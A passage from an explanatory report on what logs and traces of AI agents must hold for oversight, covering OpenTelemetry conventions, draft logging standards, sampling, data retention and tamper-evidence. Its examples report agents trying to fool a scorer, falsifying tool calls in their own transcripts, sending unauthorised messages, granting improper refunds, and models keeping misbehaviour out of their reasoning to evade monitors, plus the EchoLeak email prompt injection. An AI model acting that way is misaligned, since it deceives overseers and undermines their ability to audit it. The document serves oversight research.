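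OpenTelemetry has a free program called Weaver that can compare a company's attributes with the official list. A regulator could ask companies to pass this check before handing over their traces. The check would catch many wrong names but not wrong values. The shop's "openai" would pass because it is on the official list of providers.

### The standards written with regulation in mind

While OpenTelemetry's engineers were agreeing on names, formal standards bodies were drafting two standards on logging for AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. The European Commission asked for European standards to support the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically.

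Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the law. Once the EU formally cites the European standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The draft of 24970, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), starts from events that should trigger a log entry. It sorts these triggers into three groups:

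- *Operation* includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- *Automated monitoring* includes signs of unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and model drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs.
- *Human oversight* covers people stepping in.

Further clauses cover what each entry must contain, how to store the logs and when third parties may access them. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, entries need error codes, messages and ratings of severity and impact. They should also describe how the system handled an error, including any retries and whether it escalated the problem. For context, they include times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers.

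VDE also notes that 24970 does not impose a fixed schema (a set list of fields with set names). An annex to the draft gives a sample data structure, but companies do not have to use it, so two firms could both comply and produce logs that no single program could read.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups events by purpose. Some help people analyse hazardous situations, including risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Some indicate that a system may have changed substantially. Others support the provider's monitoring after sale or the deployer's monitoring in use. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits have extra requirements, such as recording the period of use and who reviewed the results.

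Neither standard was final in June 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and by early June it had become a final draft, usually the last stage before publication. On its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN now calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication this year, but still lists the German version as a final draft. The European standard is further behind, having gone out for comment only in May 2026, and its text can still change.

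### Recording every operation or selecting events by risk

The conventions and the standards use different criteria for what to record. Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions creates a span for a model call whether or not anything notable happened. Under the European draft, a company first works out what could go wrong with its system and then decides which events to log, so the draft depends on another draft standard about managing risk.

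The furniture shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but it illustrates the difference. With OpenTelemetry, the shop gets about eight spans for every refund, whether or not the refund was proper. If the shop followed the European draft instead, it might identify "agent pays more than £100 without approval" as a hazard and log every refund over £100 and who approved it. An investigator could then find the bad refund in seconds by looking for entries with no approver.

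Logging only selected events works only if the shop anticipated the danger. If it had worried about rude replies but not payments, its log might contain nothing useful about the refund. The OpenTelemetry trace would still include the refund call. A record of every operation is therefore better for investigating failures nobody predicted, while someone checking compliance with a known rule will usually prefer the selected events.

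Both documents acknowledge the problem. ISO/IEC's introduction says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and the European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment should help with later accidents of a given kind, but not with the first. The contrast is also less sharp in 24970 than in the European draft, because 24970 includes users' requests and their outcomes among its triggers. A company that applied those triggers broadly would log at least the beginning and end of every refund.

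### Whether one could be mapped onto the other

A company could use its OpenTelemetry traces to produce much of what the standards ask for. The lack of a fixed schema helps, because 24970 appears to let a company store its log entries as spans. In the refund trace, the start of the agent invocation would be logged as a user request and the end as its outcome. The company could not reconstruct the trace's eight spans from those two log entries.

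Some individual fields match closely. When a payment fails, under OpenTelemetry's conventions the error is recorded in an attribute named `error.type`, which might hold a value such as "timeout" or "500". This closely matches the error code in 24970, and a short program could copy one into the other for every company that follows the conventions. Times and component identifiers should be nearly as easy to copy.

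Human intervention is one of the three groups of triggers in 24970, but none of OpenTelemetry's span types for generative AI represents a person approving, changing or stopping what an agent does. OpenTelemetry allows custom attributes, so the shop could record approvals in one of its own, such as `shop.refund.approved_by`. But a program written to look for that attribute would miss the approvals at a competitor that had chosen a different name.

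Someone would have to write and maintain an agreed mapping, and the drafts do not make OpenTelemetry part of their requirements. The 2025 draft of 24970 incorporates no other standards, and the European draft incorporates three, on quality management, logging and risk. The mapping for errors and timings would be mostly clerical work, but it would have to be redone when OpenTelemetry changes its names. Before approvals could be mapped, OpenTelemetry would have to agree on an attribute for them, and companies would have to start recording it.

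## Which fields matter for safety

With content capture switched on, the furniture shop's trace contains every word of the conversation, but it does not show whether a manager approved the refund. To record that, someone would have had to think of adding an approval field before the refund happened.

### A test for including a field

Every field costs money to store, and many expose customers or trade secrets, so not everything is worth recording. A field is worth recording if someone can name the oversight question it helps answer and describe two situations that an outside reader needs to tell apart but that would leave identical records without it.

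An approvals field matters for safety because, without it, the refund trace looks the same whether or not a manager approved the refund. Token counts don't matter, at least for this purpose, because every explanation of the refund is as consistent with 1,640 tokens as with 1,700.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked backwards in a similar way, from the possible causes of an incident to the records that could confirm or rule out each one. They borrowed the method from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sorted the causes into three kinds:

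- *System factors* belong to the agent wherever it runs, such as its training, its system instructions or the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hidden commands.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan wrongly. (The label describes visible behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.)

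Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's defences had let the email through, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they wrote, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Nobody has given them those records, so the framework remains a proposal.

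They also separated what a company should put in an incident report from what it should record but share only if an investigator asks. The report would include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The company would hold back the full inputs and outputs of every component, the log of changes to training and code, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

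### Eleven fields

The table applies the test to the fields that come up most often in proposals for oversight. "Optional" means software can leave the field out and still follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. "Absent" means the conventions define no such field, though a company could invent its own.

| Field | Question it answers | Status in the OpenTelemetry conventions | Privacy or secrecy cost |
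|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and configuration version | Which system acted, and had anyone changed it? | Required if available for the requested model and agent version; absent for a silent change of model | Low for names; settings may be trade secrets |
| System instructions | What did the deployer tell the system to do? | Optional | Reveals business rules |
| User's messages and other inputs | What did the system have in front of it? | Optional | High: customers' own words |
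| Available tools and permissions | What could it have done, and what should have stopped it? | Optional for the list of tools; absent for permissions | Helps attackers choose a target |
| Tool arguments and results | What exactly did it do? | Optional | High: names, orders, payments |
| Timestamps | In what order did things happen? | Required on every span | Low, though times can help identify a person |
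| Person or agent whose authority applied | For whom was it acting? | Absent | Identifies staff or customers |
| Human approvals and overrides | Did a person agree or step in? | Absent | Exposes employees' decisions |
| Safety-filter decisions | Did a safeguard react, and what happened next? | Absent, though a stop reason may show a blocked reply | Shows attackers what filters miss |
| Reasoning text | Why did it act, by its own account? | Optional, where the provider returns it | Trade secrets; may repeat customers' data |
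| Effect on the world | What changed as a result? | Absent, beyond the optional tool result | May need bank, medical or other outside records |

Only the timestamps are sure to be on every span, and even those were missing from the transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators.

Software usually records a model's version as a name, which can stay the same when the model behind it changes. While building a system for testing agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without notice and without changing its address (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). If the company that hosts shop-chat-2 did this on a Monday and bad refunds began on the Tuesday, the shop's traces would show "shop-chat-2" on both days. The field reliably identifies the version only if it holds an identifier that changes whenever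 the weights or settings do. The shop has to get that identifier from its host.

Approvals are most useful in combination with times. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, turn rules about the order of events into logical formulas that a program can check against a log. One of their examples is a ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation. For the shop, let *r* stand for a refund over £100 and *a* for a manager's approval of it. The rule is then:

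(¬*r* U *a*) ∨ □¬*r*

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and □ "always". In words, either the refund does not happen until a manager has approved it, or it never happens. A language model labels the events in the log, and a program checks their order using ordinary logic. In the experiments, small models used this way matched or beat leading models that judged the logs unaided, so a regulator might be able to run such checks cheaply. But the shop's traces never record *a*, the manager's approval, so the check would report every refund over £100 as a violation, including those that managers had approved.

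A tool's result is easy to confuse with its effect on the world. The shop's trace contains "paid" because the payment service returned that word, but only the bank can confirm that £240 reached the customer. Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented trading agent whose own records list 3,000 shares while the broker's statement lists 2,800.

Ren and colleagues' survey of trading agents lists ten signals that a reviewer needs. Six correspond to rows in the table: reasoning, time-stamped inputs, model version and configuration, the intent and authorisation behind each order, human intervention, and records from outside the firm. The other four are messages between agents, the agent's memory, a running check of its past predictions against what happened, and a rerun of the decision on identical inputs. In the studies the survey covers, researchers most often recorded the agent's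 own reasoning and stated confidence, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of evidence. They least often recorded human intervention, outside records and reruns.

Lists of fields outside finance should probably include memory too. In the survey's running example, a trading agent reads an altered headline on the first day, stores the conclusion that a company's outlook is good, and buys the company's shares on the third and fifth days. A customer-service agent with a memory could likewise get the idea from one customer that managers always approve refunds for broken furniture, and apply it to the next fifty customers. The traces of those fifty refunds would not show where the idea came from.

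### On whose authority the agent acted

Suppose the shop also lets its staff hand batches of complaints to the agent. On the same afternoon, a clerk who may refund up to £100 and a manager who may refund up to £500 each hand it a batch. A £240 refund is allowed only if it came from the manager's batch, but whichever batch it came from, the trace shows that refund-helper called "issue_refund".

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove the general version of this. They call a lasting grant of authority to an agent a *delegation*. If nothing in the records depends on the delegation, they show, then no analysis of the records can recover it. The proof is short, because any way of dividing the actions between the clerk and the manager fits the same records. (The example printed before the proof fails to illustrate it, since the two divisions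 it compares turn out to be identical, but the proof does not rely on it.)

The tree of spans shows which step led to which, but not who authorised each step. One person's authority can cover many unconnected traces, as when an agent retries a failed payment an hour later, and a single trace can contain steps that different people authorised. Adding a session number has limited use, because retries and helper agents start new sessions, and the number does not show who passed authority to whom.

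Mishra and Sharad therefore want every event to carry a delegation identifier, separate from the trace identifier, and they want a record of each time one agent passes its authority to another. They also want all tools to describe actions with the same few verbs, at minimum read, write, share and invoke, so that one search can cover every tool. By their assessment, an OpenTelemetry span can carry a delegation identifier, but the conventions do not define one or provide a way to represent authority passing between agents. Unless the rules also cover missing identifiers, a reader cannot tell whether an action without one was never delegated or has an incomplete record.

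The two work at Splunk, a monitoring business owned by Cisco, and they propose their own design to fill the gap, so they have an interest in finding one. Their logical point still holds. Their design also protects privacy fairly well, because it does not need the text of prompts or messages. Without that text, however, it cannot establish whether an authorised action was sensible or the result of a trick. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, notes that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, logged-in user. Every authority field would be correct in such a case.

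### Model error, misconfiguration or misuse

The £240 refund could be the fault of the model, the shop or the customer. These cases look the same unless content capture is on. Even then, an investigator can only partly distinguish them because some fields are missing.

An investigator should start with the system instructions. If they required the agent to look for approvals in the shop's own records and disregard customers' accounts of them, the model failed to follow clear instructions. The investigator could then rerun the same inputs on the same version with the same settings. If the model pays the refund in 40 of 50 runs, the shop should stop using it for refunds. If it pays in only one, the model is still at fault, but the shop would have had trouble finding the problem in testing.

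If the instructions instead said to trust any customer who mentions an approval, the model followed them, and the failure was a misconfiguration by the shop. Permissions matter whatever the instructions said, because a payment tool that rejected refunds over £100 without an approval code would have stopped this refund. A shop that set no such limit is partly to blame even when the model made a plain error.

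Misuse is harder to establish. The customer wrote that a manager had agreed, and an approvals field would show that none had. Together, these records would prove that the claim was false but not that the customer knew it, since somebody in the shop might have said the refund was settled. Earlier traces could help, for instance if they contained the same claim from the same account about a table in March. Chan and colleagues had this use in mind when they wrote that logs can tie an agent's behaviour to a user's choices.

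A record of safety-filter decisions could change the interpretation of the incident again. If a filter had flagged the payment and an employee had approved it anyway, the employee's decision would matter more than anything the model did.

Often more than one of these is true. The customer lied, the model treated the lie as true, and the payment tool had no limit. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for chains of causes like this. An investigator who can see the whole chain can recommend the easiest fix, which here is probably a limit on the payment tool.

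### Behaviour that scores hide

The best evidence that reading logs is useful comes from benchmarks, where researchers can compare an agent's score with what it did. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 tests of agents on nine benchmarks, using nine models, at a cost of about $40,000. They searched the logs, which held 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, using Docent, a tool in which a language model looks through transcripts for behaviour a researcher has described.

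Researchers used Docent to search agents' runs on a benchmark of web research tasks for answers that the agents' research did not support, such as stating that a bar had wheelchair access without checking. Docent flagged 67 percent of the failed runs for this, but also 45 percent of the successful ones, which the scores did not distinguish from other successes. In eight cases, an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online.

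Very different failures can also get the same score. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number both get zero. In logs from an airline customer-service benchmark, the team found an agent that refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100, and others that charged the wrong card. The team discarded the scores of the agent behind these examples because its prompt contained real tasks from the benchmark, a flaw they also discovered by reading logs. The errors still happened, but they are little evidence of how common such errors are.

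People who checked samples of Docent's flags agreed with 87 to 100 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. They did not look for behaviour that Docent had missed, which would have taken far longer, so the true rates of the behaviour may be higher.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) returned to the airline benchmark with 13 models. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as a supposedly correct answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Another team had separately found many of the same faults.

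They then examined 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules, as the furniture shop's customer did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline that compared only their scores would have missed this difference. However, both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample.

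The researchers knew how much each refund should have been, but outside readers of live records will not. They will have to check the amounts against approvals and outside records such as bank statements, which are among the fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions do not define.

### Reasoning text

The reasoning text bears more directly on motive than any other field. In the Hugging Face case, it showed agents trying to fool a scorer that OpenAI had never switched on. In the refund case, it might show whether the model overlooked the £100 limit or noticed it and decided the customer's word was enough.

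*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains why the reasoning text can be so revealing. Developers who train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answers generally do not grade the reasoning. The model may learn to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers, where showing it would lower its reward, but still express it in the reasoning.

Providers nevertheless often withhold the raw text of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave users a model-written summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders who get the raw text may have to accept conditions on how they read it. METR (2026) reported, in early work on how well one AI model can monitor another, that OpenAI had asked it to let only OpenAI's models read transcripts that included GPT-5's reasoning.

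One safety argument for some of this secrecy is that if customers could read every line of the reasoning, the provider would be tempted to train it to sound polite and sensible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises companies in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid training reasoning to "look nice" where they can. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

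None of this justifies withholding the text from a vetted investigator. But the investigator may have to get it from the provider, because the furniture shop can record only what its host returns. The field should at least indicate whether it holds raw reasoning, a summary or nothing, so that nobody mistakes a summary for the original.

A more serious problem is that the reasoning text is becoming less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, its researchers expected monitoring to become harder. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control what they wrote, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better base models and some changes in architecture let models do more without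 written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, could increase their control over the text, as could training on text from other models. The team called these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The reasoning is often shorter and leaves out or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs.

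The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reported a similar trend on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

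Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use. The trend matters for investigating incidents as well as for live monitoring, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts such investigations as part of oversight.

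Deciding whether to pay a refund takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem, so a current model could probably do it without writing down a reason. An outside reader should therefore treat an innocent explanation, or none, as weak evidence of anything. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. But if a model writes that it is about to break a rule and then breaks it, that is fairly strong evidence that it did not simply overlook the rule.

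Ren and colleagues sensibly advise firms not to approve anything based only on the agent's own account, and to keep at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control. Regulators could treat reasoning text the same way, requesting it wherever it exists but not basing any finding on it alone.

### Harms that nobody listed

Any fixed list of fields reflects the harms its writers had in mind. Before the summer of 2026, for example, hardly anyone would have proposed a field for messages that agents leave one another in a store of software packages. Kirgis and colleagues make a related point about testing, that even the most careful evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

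Yet the Hugging Face investigators could trace nearly all the messages they sampled to their senders, because the transcripts contained the agents' actions in full. Inputs, tool arguments, results and timestamps describe what a system did, whether or not anyone expected it to be harmful. The objection applies much more strongly to approvals and safety-filter decisions, which cover only the dangers that someone has already written a rule or filter for.

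A regulator could reasonably keep the general fields fixed and expect to revise the specific ones over time. When an investigation ends with two explanations that fit the records equally well, the investigators can name the field that would have shown which was right, and the regulator can add it to the list. Some additions will suit only one industry. For example, Ren and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no place for the date to which a piece of market data applies. A reviewer needs that date to tell whether a trading agent used information that was not yet available.

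Even a well-kept list would miss some harms, because they cannot be seen in any single trace. If the agents at a thousand shops each rejected complaints slightly more often when the customer wrote poor English, every refusal might look reasonable by itself. A regulator could find the pattern only by comparing many traces with facts about the customers that the shops may have no legitimate reason to record.

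## Are the records complete?

The furniture shop's traces could have every field an investigator needs, and the trace of the £240 refund could still be missing or unreadable. This can happen in four ways:

1. *No recording.* The recording software was off, or it did not cover that step.
2. *Sampling.* The shop keeps only a share of its traces and dropped this one.
3. *No content.* The trace survives, but content capture was off.
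4. *Deletion.* The shop or its supplier deleted the record on schedule.

When an agent's file for a day is empty, it can be hard for an outside reviewer to tell whether the agent did nothing or its recorder was off.

Recording can also fail by accident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers an agent-building toolkit that can export OpenTelemetry data. The export is off until a developer turns it on, and it omits the text unless the developer turns that on too. If the spans cannot reach their destination, the agent keeps running and the toolkit drops them, by default without reporting an error. Like Langfuse, the toolkit sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, so a crash can destroy the last batch, which someone investigating the crash would particularly want.

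### Sampling before and after the event

Companies sample because most traces look alike and storing them costs money. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide from an observability vendor, notes that the standard software keeps every trace unless someone changes the setting. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, however, a rate of 1 percent or lower is often enough to represent a busy system very accurately. (In OpenTelemetry's vocabulary a "sampled" trace is one that the company kept, which could confuse an outside reader.)

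With *head sampling*, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. It usually treats the trace's identifier as a random number and keeps a fixed percentage of traces, so it records either all of a trace's spans or none of them. Nobody can recover the other traces later because, according to Honeycomb, another vendor, the software never creates their spans.

*Tail sampling* waits until most or all of a trace's spans have arrived, then applies rules such as "keep every trace with an error". The computers doing this must hold all the spans in the meantime, and if they can't keep up with the volume, they may have to switch to a cruder method.

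If a company keeps a random share *p* of its traces, the chance of losing all the evidence of an event spread over *k* traces is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The refund occupies one trace, so at 1 percent sampling it has a 99 percent chance of being lost. If the same customer made the same false claim in 100 separate conversations, the chance of losing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If any are kept, it will typically be only one or two. Raising the rate to 10 percent cuts the chance of losing all 100 to about 1 in 38,000, but any single refund still has a 90 percent chance of being lost.

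The formula assumes that the software keeps or drops each trace independently. If it decided once per customer, all 100 conversations would be kept or dropped together, and the chance of losing them all would be back to 99 percent.

Researchers lose much less from sampling. Sampling 1 percent of a million traces leaves 10,000. If 2 percent of those involve an improper refund, researchers can estimate the true rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

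Tail sampling can keep unusual traces, but the usual rules don't solve the investigator's problem. They look for errors and slow requests, and the refund was neither. Every tool call succeeded, and the whole task took nine seconds. Anthropic (2026) described this kind of failure in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all those that fit either one. The agent has permission to delete emails and nothing malfunctions, so a rule that keeps only errors would discard the trace.

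The shop could instead keep every trace that includes a call to "issue_refund". That would work even with content capture off, because the tool's name is normally on the span. A rule for refunds over £100 would need the amount, which is part of the opt-in content. Head sampling cannot use either rule, because nobody knows at the start which tools the agent will call. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port available for sampling when a model call's span begins.

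### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

Even without sampling, each company records only its own part of the work. Of the eight spans in the refund trace, the company that hosts shop-chat-2 takes part in only the three model calls. It also sees each tool's result, because the shop sends those back to the model, so the text of the last call includes the word "paid". But the host cannot check whether the £240 was actually paid, or whether a manager had approved the refund by phone.

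Anthropic ran into these limits when it studied how customers use its models as agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. The researchers had to analyse each call in isolation because they had no reliable way to link a customer's requests into sessions. They could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and they believed that many apparent data thefts were really security tests. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where Anthropic is in effect also the deployer. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering.

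The shop, by contrast, can record every step of its own agent's work, but it cannot see that the same customer is telling the same story to forty other shops. The host might see this if those shops also rent its models and it can search across their records.

Joining the two sets of records would require an identifier that appears in both. OpenTelemetry has a suitable one, `gen_ai.response.id`, which identifies the model's reply, but recording it is recommended, not required. If the shop recorded it, the host could look up the reply in its own logs and confirm its text and which model produced it. To connect all the calls in one task, the shop would also have to send the host a session or trace identifier. Someone would then need permission to read both sets of records while both still existed.

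### How long providers keep prompts and replies

The provider often deletes its copy first. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers using their APIs in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's guide to its data controls and three Anthropic documents: *How long do you store my organization's data?*, *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*.

| Arrangement | Prompts and replies | Main exceptions |
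|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not kept | Images that may show child sexual abuse; specific customers under investigation for severe risks |
| Anthropic, default | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged content kept up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 |
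| Anthropic, zero retention | Not kept | Flagged content kept up to 2 years; results of safety classifiers |
| Anthropic, "Covered Models" | Kept at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |

Zero retention needs the provider's approval, and it does not cover every feature. Records from agents that run on the provider's own systems are often kept much longer. OpenAI stores the working data of agents built with one of its services until the customer deletes that data, and Anthropic does the same with the transcripts of most of its hosted agents. For business customers who use its compliance service, Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' computers for six years by default. An investigator who arrives in the third month might therefore find the full transcript of a programmer's session but no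 records from the agent that paid the refund.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about retaining data from their most capable models. Anthropic requires retention for its Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI agrees about this danger, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the company believed it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data.

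OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text but only the customer holds the keys. When the checks find something, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity, but do not see the text. Anthropic has announced an option for customers to hold the retained data, which it will phase in from autumn 2026.

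This better protects the privacy of the shop's customers but probably makes an investigator's work harder. The provider could confirm that an alert had gone off but could not show what caused it. Only the deployer would have a full copy, and the investigator may be looking into the deployer's own conduct.

### How to find gaps without trusting the operator

An outsider can test whether the shop's records are complete by comparing them with something the shop does not control. Asking the shop reveals only what it believes or wants to say.

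*Bills* are the easiest records to compare with traces, because providers charge by the token and traces usually include token counts. OpenAI treats billing and usage data as separate from customers' content, so these totals should remain available even under zero retention. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 complaints a day, each as long as the refund conversation, which used 4,300 input tokens. The traces for a 30-day month should total about 1.29 billion input tokens. If the host billed the shop for 1.5 billion, 14 percent of the billed input has no trace. There could be an innocent reason, such as a second application on the same account. Totals are too coarse to reveal one missing conversation in 300,000, and they can't reveal that a trace left out the payment if it included all the model calls.

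*Network records* from the company that runs the shop's servers can help reveal missing tool calls. They would show a connection to the payment service at 15:04 even if the shop's traces showed none. They rarely show what the connection was for, because the traffic is normally encrypted.

*A counterparty's logs* are better evidence. For example, a payment service keeps its own list of refunds for its own purposes. If a refund on that list has no matching trace, a trace is definitely missing. This check works well for payments, but many actions, such as reading a customer's file, have no counterparty.

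*Sequence numbers* let a reader find gaps using only the file itself. If the software numbers every trace as it begins, before any sampling decision, then a file that jumps from 4,117 to 4,119 is missing one. The shop could keep a one-line entry for each trace it deliberately dropped, so that a reader can distinguish those from losses. Numbering cannot reveal an action that never started a trace. It also fails if someone renumbers the whole file, or if someone deletes the newest traces and no outsider knows how high the count had reached.

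If matching every item would take too long, an outsider can draw a random sample from an independent list and look for each sampled item in the records. The Hugging Face investigators did this with messages from the agents' message board, though that list was incomplete. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages agents sent through the package store.

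Suppose an outsider draws 100 refunds at random from the payment service's list and finds a trace for every one. If a share *m* of all refunds had no trace, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)^100, which is 5 percent when *m* is about 0.03. The outsider can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 3 percent of refunds have no trace. If one of the 100 had no trace, that limit would rise to about 4.7 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would require a sample of about 3,000 refunds, all with traces.

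The calculation depends on some assumptions:

- The payment service's list includes every refund, and the shop had no hand in making it.
- The draw is random, and the shop handed over its traces before learning which refunds were in it.
- Each match is correct. Two £240 refunds a minute apart are easy to confuse.

A clean sample is also weak evidence against deliberate deletion. In a year with 100,000 refunds, 3 percent missing would be 3,000 traces. If the shop deleted a single embarrassing trace, a sample of 100 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that refund. An investigator who suspects deletion should check every refund over £100. A program can do this quickly if both sides recorded the order number.

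### Does recording everything cost too much?

Companies object that keeping every trace is expensive and creates a store of sensitive text that someone might steal or misuse.

The objection about cost comes mostly from busy web services. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies consider sampling if they produce 1,000 or more traces a second, and says sampling may not be worthwhile if they produce tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop's 10,000 complaints a day come to about one every nine seconds. At roughly four characters a token, the text of each conversation is under 20 kilobytes, so a year of them would fit on a phone. An observability vendor would charge more than the price of storage alone, but tail sampling is expensive too, and can take dozens or hundreds of computers on a large system. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, a guide from the open-source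 AI tool MLflow, advises developers not to sample at all when they trace language models and agents.

Cost is a more serious problem for companies that run agents on the scale of OpenAI's tests, where one transcript could contain millions of tokens. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies use cheaper storage for traces they would otherwise drop but might need "just in case". These traces would be slower to search, but an investigator can wait a day for results.

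The risk to privacy is harder to answer, because storing more conversations does expose more people. OpenAI says that for many organisations, letting a provider keep their text would conflict with their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. But nearly all the tests above work without the text, using identifiers, times, token counts, tool names and perhaps an order number. A company could keep those for every trace and delete the conversations much sooner, except where the agent did something consequential, such as paying out more than £100. It would still lose the text of any conversation that only later turned out to matter, but an investigator would know that the conversation took place and which companies to ask about it.

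## Can the records be shown to be unaltered?

Suppose the furniture shop did keep the trace of the £240 refund. Before handing over the file, an employee could change 240 to 24, or add a line in which a manager approves the payment. In an ordinary file, an investigator might see no sign of either change.

People use "tamper-proof" loosely for several different properties. A record is *tamper-proof* if nobody can change it, which is hardly possible for a file on a computer that someone else controls. Paper comes closer. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not delete the log. A record is *tamper-evident* if any change leaves a mismatch that a reader can find. It is *authentic* if it comes from its stated source. The source can show this with a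 digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An authentic record can still be false, because the source could have altered it before signing.

### An intruder, the operator or the agent

An *outside intruder* who breaks into the shop's systems may want to erase the evidence. Intruders usually break in after some entries have already been written, so those entries are genuine and only need protecting from later changes.

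The *operator*, here the shop, is harder to guard against. It has controlled the machine, the software and the keys since the first day, and it may be the party under investigation.

The *AI agent* is the newest of the three parties that might alter the records. It may be able to run commands on the machine that records it. The agents in the Hugging Face case could do this when they falsified tool calls in their own transcripts.

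### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*Y*(*j*) = H(*Y*(*j* − 1), *D*(*j*))

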